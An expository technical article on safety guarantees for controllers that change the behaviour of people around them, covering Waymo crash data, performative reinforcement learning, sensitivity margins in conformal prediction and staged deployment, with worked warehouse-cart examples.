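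The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody has mileage data for them. Insurance data allow a comparison with newer cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims in 25.3 million miles than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than those in latest-generation cars.

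The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%, which accounts for chance variation in the 64 crashes but not for errors in judging the descriptions.

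The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% lower rate of injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and IIHS used regional mileage, which may understate the human crash rate on the busy streets where robotaxis operate. IIHS also objects that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

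The mix of crash types also changed. In Waymo's data, there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Human crash records were therefore a poor guide to this driver's remaining risks.

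### What on-policy evidence covers

Waymo's crash counts are on-policy evidence, meaning the driver under evaluation produced the data. They require no coverage coefficient, importance weights or model of other road users, because the recorded crashes already include the situations that the cars' decisions led to and how people responded. The human data serve only as a comparison.

The evidence applies to the places, roads and period in which the cars drove. It covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little snow, and provides little information about motorways or icy roads. Waymo pools results from all the software and hardware it has used without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes after the first 7.1 million miles, close to the current 82%, so the advantage has lasted through many software updates. About a third of the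 miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent software has a large share of the total. But safety could have worsened recently without much change in the cumulative average.

When Waymo releases new software, the earlier miles become logs of an older policy. Suppose a release has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The 95% upper limit on its rate of such crashes is 3/10, or 0.30 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.21. The limit falls below the benchmark after a little over 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could drive that far within weeks, but only after deploying the release. Before deployment, the company relies on simulation, other tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The crash counts also can't show how road users will behave once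 they have adapted to streets where automated cars are common.

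## How does a deployed controller change its own environment?

Deploying a new controller has a performative effect if it changes the rule by which pedestrians react. The transition probabilities then change too, so the same action in the same state no longer has the consequences it had in the log. If the new controller only makes pedestrians step back more often than the old one did, they may still be reacting by the same rule.

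### Old reactions or a new rule?

A change in which vehicles people follow can be mistaken for a change in how they drive. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 63 people in a driving simulator and varied the share of automated trucks in traffic. When the share rose from 20% to 80%, the drivers spent less of their following time at gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds, 18.1% instead of 28.5%. They kept the same gaps as before behind each type of vehicle. The overall figure fell because they left more room behind trucks than behind cars at every share, and the time they spent behind a truck rose from 8% to 48%.

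If the state includes the type of vehicle ahead, a model fitted at the 20% share of trucks can predict this change. Without that variable, the model would need new transition probabilities for each share. Each participant drove for only about half an hour in total, so the experiment couldn't detect habits that take weeks to form.

Engineers could in principle turn any changing rule into a fixed one by adding people's expectations of the controller to the state. But they can't record those expectations, and the old log contains data only from people who were used to the old controller.

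### How the rule changes

People learn how a controller behaves. A pedestrian who has seen the cart wait every day for months may start to cross without looking. Adam Millard-Ball used game theory in 2018 to argue that if a car always gives way, everyone else does best by going first.

An opponent looks for patterns in a controller's behavior to exploit. A thief might discover that a delivery robot stops for anyone who stands in front of it. Opponents can also switch tactics abruptly after a small change in the controller. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives these abrupt switches as a reason not to assume that an environment responds smoothly.

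The people who supervise a machine can also change their behavior. Suppose an attendant with an emergency stop prevents 80% of the collisions that a cart would otherwise cause. After months without an accident, the attendant pays less attention and prevents only 60%. The collision rate doubles, although the cart and the pedestrians behave as before.

Copies of a controller can also change one another's environment. Suppose two carts collide if they meet at a junction and both go. The old carts went 2% of the time, so a single new cart that always goes would collide in 2% of its encounters with them. Once every cart has the new controller, carts collide in every encounter, which is 50 times as often.

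### How drivers and pedestrians behave around automated cars

Field studies have mostly looked at the first of these causes. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people drive differently when they merely believe another car is automated. On a quiet road in the Netherlands, 18 men repeatedly met the same test car, driven by the same professional driver at the same speeds. In some runs, the car had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side.

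Participants signalled by hand the last moment at which they would still have pulled out in front of an approaching car. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car looked automated. Some then read that it drove very safely, and their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Others read that it could miss changes around it, and their average barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. The drop immediately after the positive text was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was not. Participants also left a shorter gap when they moved back in after overtaking the "automated" car. When they followed it, about half kept a longer distance than usual and half a shorter one, with no significant difference overall. Signalling carries no risk, so people might be more cautious when they actually pull out.

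*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings of real traffic around Waymo's cars. It compares 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which a human driver cut in front of another human driver nearby.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
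| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The median gap was about two metres shorter in front of the Waymo car, but the shortest gaps were less common there. The difference in medians remained when the researchers compared cases at similar speeds. In 91% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the car cutting in was moving at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment.

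This study doesn't establish that people treat automated cars differently. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo car leaves more room ahead than human drivers do, which may explain part of the result. The recordings may also be unrepresentative. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared the same public dataset with independent recordings from Phoenix. When a queue of cars set off, Waymo's cars in Phoenix followed the vehicle ahead by about two seconds, less than the lowest value in the public dataset.

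*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* found that people followed automated cars at shorter and less variable time gaps than they followed human drivers, and attributed this to a change in their behaviour. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used data from Lyft's automated cars to examine three other explanations: differences in traffic situations, the automated cars' steadier driving, and differences in general driving characteristics between automated cars and human drivers. All three contributed to the shorter gaps. A driver with fixed habits may therefore follow an automated car more closely because it drives more smoothly.

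People's attitudes toward automated cars also affect how they behave around them. Soni and colleagues describe a Chinese field test with ten drivers, in which those who trusted automated cars followed them more closely and sceptics kept a longer distance. Soni and colleagues found no consensus on whether pedestrians and cyclists behave differently when they recognise a car as automated. In a 2020 experiment, cyclists gave way to an automated car more often after reading negative information about it.

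These studies compare people's behaviour around two kinds of vehicle over a short period. To observe a rule changing, researchers would have to study the same streets for months or years as automated cars became common.

### A model in which the rule depends on the policy

In an ordinary MDP, the transition probabilities don't depend on which policy is running. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. Deploying policy π produces an MDP, M(π). Let V(π′, π) be the total reward of running π′ in M(π).

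A policy π is performatively optimal if it has the highest V(π, π), its value in the environment it creates. It is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every other policy π′. If engineers deploy a stable policy, collect new data and look for a policy that does better in the resulting environment, they won't find one.

Verification on old logs estimates the new policy's value in the environment produced by the old policy, but after deployment what matters is its value in the environment it produces itself. One response is to retrain repeatedly, each time deploying a policy, recording data, and computing the best policy for the environment in those data to deploy next.

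### Re-verifying the cart

Suppose the cart goes at a fraction x of crossings and waits at the rest. Waiting is safe. When the cart goes, the collision risk is 0.005 + 0.02x, which rises with x because pedestrians become less careful (or more impatient) as the cart goes more often. The warehouse operator permits a risk of 0.005 per crossing, averaged over all crossings, and wants the cart to go as often as this limit allows.

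The old cart almost never went, so the risk per go in the log is 0.005. We assume that the engineers measure every risk exactly. Verification on the old data permits x = 1, since 1 × 0.005 is within the budget. After deployment, the risk per go is 0.025, and the cart uses five times its budget. The engineers then use the new risk to calculate the next permitted share, 0.005/0.025 = 0.2, and repeat the process.

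| Deployment | Share of goes | Risk per go after deployment | Risk per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50% | 2.50% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.61% | 0.90% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 1.12% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.39% | 0.62% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 1.22% | 0.44% |
| Limit | 0.39 | 1.28% | 0.50% |

The share approaches 0.39, the value at which the share allowed by the measured risk equals the share already in use. Until then, every second deployment exceeds the budget, even though each one passed verification on the latest data. Near the limit, each round multiplies the remaining distance by about 0.61.

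With a different response, such as a risk per go of 0.001 + 0.024x², the process never settles. Verification again permits x = 1 at first, the risk rises to 0.025, and the next share is 0.2. The risk per go is then only 0.00196, so the calculation permits x = 1 again. The cart keeps alternating between 1 and 0.2, with an average risk of 1.27% per crossing, about two and a half times the budget. A share of about 0.57 would reproduce itself, but each round multiplies a small distance from that share by about 1.8, so the process moves away from it.

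Smaller steps can help. If the engineers move only halfway from the current share to the newly permitted one, the same cart's share goes from almost 0 to 0.5, then 0.61, then 0.56, and settles at 0.57. The risk still slightly exceeds the budget at the second step, when it is 0.60% per crossing.

### Why a stable policy may be a poor one

In the first cart example, 0.39 is also the largest share that keeps the realised risk within the budget, so the stable policy is the best one. In general, a stable policy may not be the best. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If a policy takes action a with probability θ, action a earns ½ − εθ per step and action b earns ½ + εθ, for a small positive ε. Action b earns more whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy is to always take b, which earns ½ per step. A policy with θ = ¼ earns ½ + ε/8 per step,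 because taking action a some of the time increases what action b earns.

Suppose the cart has no risk budget and instead weighs time saved against collisions, with one collision cancelling out the time saved by 100 goes. The risk per go is again 0.005 + 0.02x. Going is worthwhile if its risk is below 1% and harmful if it is above 1%, so the only stable share is 0.25, where the risk is exactly 1%. At this share, collisions cancel out the entire benefit of going. The optimal share is half that, 0.125. Each go then has a risk of 0.75% and a net benefit of a quarter of the time it saves, and there are fewer than half as many collisions per crossing as at the stable share.

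Retraining misses this benefit because it treats the measured risk as fixed. At a share of 0.2, for example, the risk per go is 0.9%, so going every time comes out as the best choice. The calculation leaves out the risk that going more often would add to every other go.

### When does retraining settle?

Plain retraining would make this second cart alternate between never going and always going, because the best policy changes abruptly when the risk crosses 1%. Mandal and colleagues make the best policy change gradually by subtracting a penalty, called a regulariser, that discourages a policy from concentrating on a few state-action pairs. The penalty is (λ/2)‖d‖², where d is the discounted occupancy and λ sets the penalty's strength.

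In the cart example, the penalty is (λ/2)(x² + (1 − x)²), and each round changes the share from x to ½ + (0.5 − 2x)/(2λ), as long as the new share is between 0 and 1. The difference between two starting shares is divided by λ in each round, so retraining converges if λ is above 1. But the penalty also changes where the share settles. With λ = 2, it settles at 0.42 instead of 0.25. The risk per go is then 1.33%, and the warehouse would be better off if the cart never went.

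The general theorem limits how strongly the environment may respond. If two policies have occupancies that differ by a distance D, their rewards may differ by at most ε_r·D and their transition probabilities by at most ε_p·D. For a model with S states and discount factor γ, retraining converges to a stable policy of the regularised problem if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

For a small grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and an ε_p of only 0.01, the formula requires λ to be above 18.75 million. The penalty is then at least 9.4 million for any policy, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if each step earns at most 1. The reward would therefore have little effect on the guaranteed policy, which would mostly minimise the penalty.

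Experiments by Mandal and colleagues suggest that much weaker regularisation can be enough. One agent steered an actor through a grid where some cells carried a penalty, and other agents could override its moves by taking a small penalty. The first agent retrained repeatedly, and the others adjusted to each new policy. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the others responded very sharply. With a smoother response, it settled only if λ was large enough. The researchers also tried moving one step towards a better policy in each round instead of computing the best one. This converged when the steps were small and diverged when they were large.

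Retraining also has a coverage problem, because each round's data come from the policy deployed at the time. The finite-sample theorem therefore assumes that the next policy's occupancy is at most B times the current policy's. The number of samples needed per round grows with B², so a large change in policy needs much more data.

If the environment's response can jump, there may be no stable policy. Suppose the risk per go is 0.1% when the cart goes at up to half the crossings and 2.5% when it goes more often. With a budget of 0.5% per crossing, a measured risk of 0.1% permits the cart to go at every crossing, but doing so raises the risk to 2.5%. At that risk, the budget permits it to go at only 20% of crossings, which lowers the risk to 0.1% again.

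Mandal studies engineers who instead draw each run's policy at random from a fixed mixture. He proves that an algorithm can always find a locally stable mixture, however abruptly the environment responds. Local stability means that no alternative choice of actions looks better on average in the states that the deployed policies visit. A policy that goes to states they rarely visit may still be much better. Ruling this out requires global stability, and in some environments no mixture is even close to globally stable.

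Stability also doesn't guarantee that a mixture stays within a risk limit. A cart that alternates between shares of 1 and 0.2 is already using a mixture, and it exceeds its limit on average. Mandal's results also assume that the environment responds to the policy drawn for each run. Pedestrians who see both kinds of behaviour are more likely to respond to the overall mixture, which those results don't cover.

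### Responses that build up slowly

People need time to learn, so an environment may respond to a new controller gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making the new transition probabilities and rewards depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the policy stays the same and the influence of the past fades quickly enough, the environment eventually stops changing.

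Suppose the risk of a go is 0.5% when the first cart starts going at every crossing, and each week it moves halfway towards its final value of 2.5%. The risk is 1.5% after one week and 2.0% after two, and it takes five weeks to come within 0.1 percentage points of 2.5%. A test at the end of the first week would understate the long-run risk by one percentage point.

Engineers can retrain the policy after every round of data collection, but each retraining then uses little data, collected while the environment is still changing. They can also keep the policy for several rounds and retrain on only the last, which gives the environment time to settle but discards the earlier data. Rank and colleagues propose a third method, which also keeps the policy for several rounds but retrains on data from all of them, with more from recent rounds. With three rounds and the weighting used in their main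 experiments, the rounds contribute about 30%, 33% and 37% of the data.

Both methods with delayed retraining provably can work with less regularisation than immediate retraining if the environment depends strongly on its past and only weakly on the current policy. The mixed method also needs fewer samples per round when the environment changes slowly.

Rank and colleagues tested the methods on a similar grid, where a second agent could override the first. In each round, the second agent combined its previous policy with its response to the first agent's new policy. The response had a weight of 50% in one experiment and 15% in the other. The mixed method settled fastest in both experiments, averaged over 20 trials. The researchers measured how far each run was from its own final behaviour, so this comparison doesn't show which method found the best policy.

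### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first method proven to come as close as desired to a performatively optimal policy using a number of policy evaluations that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. The method evaluates each policy in the environment that policy creates. It changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two results, and repeats this for many directions. It then uses the differences to estimate which change would improve the policy most, and takes a small step in that direction.

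Suppose each collision cancels out the time saved by 100 goes. Engineers whose controller has a share of 0.2 could deploy shares of 0.19 and 0.21 and compare them. After pedestrians have adjusted, the net benefit per 100 crossings equals the time saved by 2.3 goes at a share of 0.19 and by 1.7 goes at 0.21. The engineers would therefore reduce the share, moving towards the optimum of 0.125, whereas retraining would raise it to 1.

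The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state with some minimum frequency. The regularisation must also outweigh the environment's response, so the optimum is again that of a regularised problem.

Chen and Huang compared their method with repeated retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions. The reward for an action was the probability that the policy chose it. Both methods started by choosing all actions equally often, so every action gave a reward of ¼ and retraining never changed the policy. The new method found a better policy. Always taking the same action, for example, gives a reward of 1 per step.

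In this test, by symmetry, no small change to the starting policy has a first-order effect on its value, although better policies exist. The theorem's condition on regularisation rules out such points, so the test doesn't satisfy it. Small errors in the estimated differences probably moved the algorithm away from the starting policy.

The method also requires far too many deployments for a real warehouse. The simulation used 401 steps with 2,000 policy evaluations each, or about 800,000 in total. If pedestrians needed a week to adjust to each policy, this would take more than 15,000 years. If engineers had only one number to choose, such as the cart's share of goes, they could need only a few carefully chosen deployments, but each would still expose people to a risk that nobody had measured beforehand.

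### Responses that lower the risk

People may also become more careful around a machine that moves more often. Suppose the risk per go is 0.01 − 0.006x, because pedestrians look up more when they expect the cart to go. With a budget of 0.005 per crossing, the old data permit a share of x = 0.5. After that deployment, the risk per go falls to 0.007, which permits a share of 0.71, and the next two rounds permit 0.875 and 1. The risk per crossing always stays within the budget, between 0.0035 and 0.0042. Verification on the old data therefore sets the share too low for this cart, and re-verifying after each deployment safely raises it. Before the first deployment, however, no one can tell from the old log whether the risk will rise or fall.

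## Can a guarantee survive a change the controller causes?

Most certificates computed from logs depend on the unstated premise that the transition probabilities are the same whichever controller is acting. Baheri and Wei list it among the assumptions behind their certificate for language-model agents. A file system carries out a "delete" command the same way whoever issued it, so the premise is sound there as long as the model records everything relevant about the command, such as the file's location.

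Pedestrians are different because the risk also depends on whether they expect carts to wait, while the model may record only that someone is three metres away and that the cart goes. The premise can also fail in just one part of a system. In Baheri and Wei's simulated file system, the agent needs confirmation before it changes protected files, and it receives that confirmation with a fixed probability. A person giving confirmation might approve requests more readily after months without a mistake.

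A guarantee can survive such a response if engineers know a limit on its size.

### A margin for the response

Suppose that deploying the new policy changes each row by an L1 distance of at most L × D, where D is the distance between the old and new policies and L is the environment's sensitivity. The confidence sets from the log contain the old rows. If engineers widen each set by L × D, the sets also contain the new rows, and robust value iteration gives a valid bound for the system after deployment. The list of possible next states must still be complete, because the widened sets don't cover a new kind of event.

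In each row, the wider set lets at most LD/2 more probability move to the most dangerous next state, so the bound rises by at most TLD/2 over T steps. Baheri and Wei proved the same inequality, with the same algebra, for facts missing from the state.

For the cart, let D be the change in the share of crossings at which it goes. In the first example of a performative effect, as this share rose from 0 to 1, the risk of a go rose by two percentage points and the probability of safe passage fell by the same amount, so L is 0.04. The old cart went at 2% of crossings, so D is 0.98 for "always go". The upper limit on the risk of one go rises from 1.49% to 3.45%, and the bound for 20 crossings rises from 25.9% to 50.4%.

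A smaller policy change needs a much smaller margin. For a cart that goes at 10% of crossings, D is 0.08, and the margin adds 0.16 percentage points to the risk at each crossing. If the engineers divide the 5% error between waiting and going, this margin raises the bound for 20 crossings from 6.8% to 9.7%.

The bound becomes useless when the sensitivity is high or the run is long. For "always go" over 20 crossings, it is 73% with L = 0.1 and 97% with L = 0.3. With L = 0.04, the allowance TLD/2 exceeds 1 after 51 crossings. More data can't reduce the margin. Even with an unlimited log and a risk of exactly 1% per go under the old policy, the bound for 20 crossings would still be 45%.

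The margin also complicates certificates that cover every controller behind a filter. Engineers have to use the largest D that the filter permits or compute a separate bound for each controller.

### Planning around people who respond

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies a margin of this kind to the paths of pedestrians and vehicles. The engineers start with a fixed prediction of a pedestrian's path. The score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during that run. The planner chooses a sequence of controls that keeps the car safely away from every position within a radius r of the prediction.

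In each round, the engineers deploy the current plan many times and find a radius q that covers a high share of the recorded scores. Before they deploy the next plan, they enlarge this radius so that

r_next ≥ q + β · (largest change in the controls).

The constant β is the sensitivity of the pedestrian's path to the controls. If the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, met both plans, the distance between the two paths would never exceed β times the largest change in the controls. Any run that scores at most q under the old plan therefore scores at most r_next under the new one. This step uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that may shift by a limited amount, and treats the pedestrian's response as the shift.

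The rule is circular, because the next plan depends on the radius and the radius depends on the next plan. The engineers can search for the smallest radius that works, computing a new plan for each candidate. They can also use a formula if they know the largest change in the controls per unit of radius. Let κ be β times this number. If κ is below 1, the next radius is

- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most the current radius r
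- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the next plan keeps a new run safe with probability at least 1 − α. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used α = 10% and δ = 5%. With 1,000 runs per round, q must cover 93.9%, instead of 90%, of the recorded runs to allow for chance variation. With fewer than 150 runs, the formula gives no valid radius.

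The confidence level applies to each update separately, so over 19 updates the permitted errors add up to 95%. The engineers can correct this with a small adjustment. If they divide a total error of 5% among the updates, q has to cover 95.5% of the runs.

### What the guarantee assumes

A finite β exists if the system is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small difference in position or control leads to at most a proportional difference at the next step. People don't always behave this way. A pedestrian might cross in front of a slow car but wait for a slightly faster one, and the pedestrian's paths in the two cases would soon be metres apart.

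The engineers also need a first radius that is large enough to be safe before they have any data on how pedestrians respond to the first plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one that is valid for every permitted plan. On a narrow street, this radius may be so large that no plan satisfies it. Every later radius must also be small enough to allow a feasible plan.

The engineers usually want the radius to settle, although safety doesn't require it. The convergence theorem assumes that some radius reproduces itself. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from that radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. With κ = 0.2, the distance at least halves in each round.

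### The car and the quadcopter

In the first simulation, a car drove past a pedestrian who moved away from it. The researchers deliberately left this response out of the prediction. With the margin, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and the predicted region kept its 90% coverage. When they recalibrated in each round without the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the radius had stabilised. Two methods that calibrated only once had a smaller radius of about 0.54 and a route that scored better on the controller's objective, but their coverage also fell almost to zero. Leaving the predicted region didn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car.

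In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The first radius was 8 m and the first measured q was about 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the formula gives a next radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 m. After five updates, the radius had fallen to about 1 m. The quadcopter made better progress towards its goal, and coverage stayed above 90%.

This second test provides little evidence that the margin is necessary, because no method caused a collision, even the one that recalibrated without the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among aircraft that all avoided collisions, so they hardly reacted to the changes in policy. The convergence theorem also doesn't apply to this test, where κ = 0.6 and the factor 2κ/(1 − κ) is 3, so it doesn't explain why the radius settled.

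### Where the sensitivity comes from

A log recorded under one policy can't reveal the sensitivity, because it doesn't show how people behave under any other policy.

One option is to derive β from known limits on how strongly each step depends on the one before. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for this, but the β it produces can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Suppose each step can magnify an existing difference in the pedestrian's position by 5%. The accumulated factor in the formula is then 209 after 50 steps and 2,610 after 100, so even a tiny change in the controls would require a very large radius.

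The engineers can instead try plans for several radii and measure how much the pedestrian's path changes between them. Under further assumptions, this gives an upper limit on β with a stated confidence, and the probability that the limit is wrong adds to δ. But to cover small radii, they have to deploy the plans whose safety is in question. If they use a simulator, its model of the pedestrian must already respond to the plans as a real pedestrian would.

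In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) extended the method to teams of robots and obtained the constants by both derivation and simulation. For six drones sharing a load, they used the equations of motion and limits on the unknown forces to derive upper limits of 0.106 and 0.324 on the sensitivities of the two types of drone. They then simulated pairs of missions with the same random events but different safety margins, and every measured sensitivity was below the derived limit. This check isn't possible with people, because nobody can repeat a real encounter with the same pedestrian in the same state of mind.

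In their other two studies, Cherenson and Panagou simply chose the constants, with values from 1.6 to 11.6. In one, ground and aerial robots moved in formation around obstacles. With the constants set to zero, coverage fell below the 90% target and more robots collided with obstacles. Coverage for the aerial robots also fell below the target when each robot allowed for changes in its own margin but not in the others'.

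A constant that is too large keeps the guarantee valid but slows improvement. When a single radius is larger than necessary, each update closes 1/(1 + κ) of the gap between it and q. That fraction is 62.5% with κ = 0.6, but less than 10% with κ = 9.4, one of the values in the formation study.

### Risk control when the threshold changes behaviour

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider models with a single adjustable threshold. A lender, for example, might approve applications automatically if the predicted risk of default is low enough and send the rest to a human reviewer. The method starts with a threshold that causes no loss, such as sending every application to the reviewer. In each round, the lender relaxes the threshold as far as possible while keeping

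estimated loss + statistical allowance + τ × (change in threshold)

within the permitted risk. The process stops when the steps become small.

If τ is at least the true sensitivity, then with probability 1 − δ every threshold in the sequence meets the risk limit. This probability covers the whole sequence, unlike the confidence level in the car study. The final threshold is also more cautious than necessary by at most a set amount.

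The cart example shows the effect of a wrong constant. The risk of a go is again 0.005 + 0.02x when the share of goes is x, the permitted risk is 0.5% per crossing, and the engineers measure risks exactly. They start from a cart that almost never goes and choose the largest share x that satisfies x(0.005 + τx) ≤ 0.005.

| Assumed rise in the risk of a go (τ) | First new share | Actual risk per crossing |
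|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.50% |
| 1 percentage point | 0.50 | 0.75% |
| 2 percentage points (correct) | 0.39 | 0.50% |
| 4 percentage points | 0.30 | 0.32% |

With the correct value, the cart reaches the best permitted share in one step, whereas plain re-verification repeatedly exceeded the limit before reaching that share. With half the correct value, the first deployment exceeds the limit by 50%. With twice the correct value, the cart's first share is lower than necessary, but two more rounds raise it to 0.37 and then 0.38 without exceeding the limit.

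Li and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation where applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if this would get them approved. The true sensitivity was at most 1.38, which they could check because they had programmed the applicants' response. Values of τ above the true sensitivity kept the risk within its limit but needed more rounds as τ increased. Some lower values, such as 0.5, also kept the final risk within the limit, although the theorem doesn't cover them. For real applications, they recommend using knowledge of the field to estimate the range of the sensitivity and choosing a high enough τ.

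### Deploying in stages

Because the margin is proportional to the change in policy, engineers can keep it small by deploying a new controller in stages and collecting new data at each one, but small stages take a lot of data. Suppose the cart's share of goes rises by 0.1 per stage, which requires a margin of 0.2 percentage points on the risk of a go. If that risk is about 1%, measuring it to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 goes. Halving the increase per stage halves the margin but doubles the number of stages. Halving the statistical error to match takes four times as many goes per stage, so the engineers need eight times as many goes in total. They also have to wait for pedestrians to adjust before each measurement.

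Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, deploy in stages without a sensitivity margin. After each deployment, they measure a new radius and move the old one most of the way towards it, 80% or 90% in their main experiments. They prove that the process converges if the combined response of the planner and the other agents is weak enough. The safety guarantee applies only at the point of convergence.

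In a simulation with three vehicles, a single calibration left 40.4% of the actual positions outside the predicted regions, compared with a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%, and also retraining the predictor in each round reduced it to 7.1%. But when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds without retraining, the regions began to change again. They concluded that the point of convergence was unstable.

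Earlier stages show how people have responded so far, but the next response may be stronger. In the example of an abrupt response, the risk of a go is 0.1% if the cart goes at up to half the crossings and 2.5% if it goes more often. After five stages, with shares from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimated sensitivity would be zero. At a share of 0.6, the risk per crossing is 1.5%, three times the permitted 0.5%. The stages don't preserve the guarantee, but they limit the damage, since going straight to "always go" would have raised the risk to 2.5%.

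Engineers also need a fallback. When no update satisfies their inequality, Cherenson and Panagou return to the first, cautious margin, which they assume is still safe. This assumption may fail with people, because pedestrians who have got used to a faster cart may not immediately return to their old habits when the engineers restore the original margin.

### Worst-case limits and explicit assumptions

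Engineers don't need a sensitivity constant if they plan for the worst that other people could do. Suppose the cart takes two seconds to clear a crossing and nobody nearby moves faster than 3 metres per second. If the cart goes only when no one is within 6 metres of its path, nobody can reach it in time, whatever they have learned about carts. The guarantee depends on the assumed maximum speed, so it could fail if someone cycles past at 5 metres per second. Assuming a maximum of 8 metres per second would cover that cyclist, but the cart would have to wait until no one was within 16 metres of its path, and on a busy walkway it might hardly ever go. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider such worst-case methods too conservative for this reason.

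An assume-guarantee statement pairs a guarantee with the condition on the environment that it requires. For example, Baheri and Wei's theorem guarantees that the risk is below the certified limit if the transition probabilities don't depend on the controller and the other assumptions hold. For the cart, we could assume that the risk of a go stays at or below 0.5% and guarantee a risk of at most 9.5% over 20 crossings. This calculation needs no sensitivity constant, but we can't tell from the old log whether the assumption will hold after deployment.

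Someone therefore has to check the assumption while the new controller is running. Confirming a risk below 0.5% with 95% confidence takes 598 runs without a collision, and the first sign of a violation may be an accident. It is safer to base the assumption on a more frequent event. For example, the engineers could assume that at most 2% of pedestrians step out within three metres of a moving cart. If that share doubled to 4%, a check of 500 encounters would detect the change about 84% of the time. The engineers would still need evidence of how often stepping out that close leads to a collision.

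If the assumption is false, the statement is still correct but no longer guarantees anything about the cart. The operator then needs a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the same assumption. Waiting at every crossing may not qualify, because its risk was also measured with pedestrians used to the old cart.
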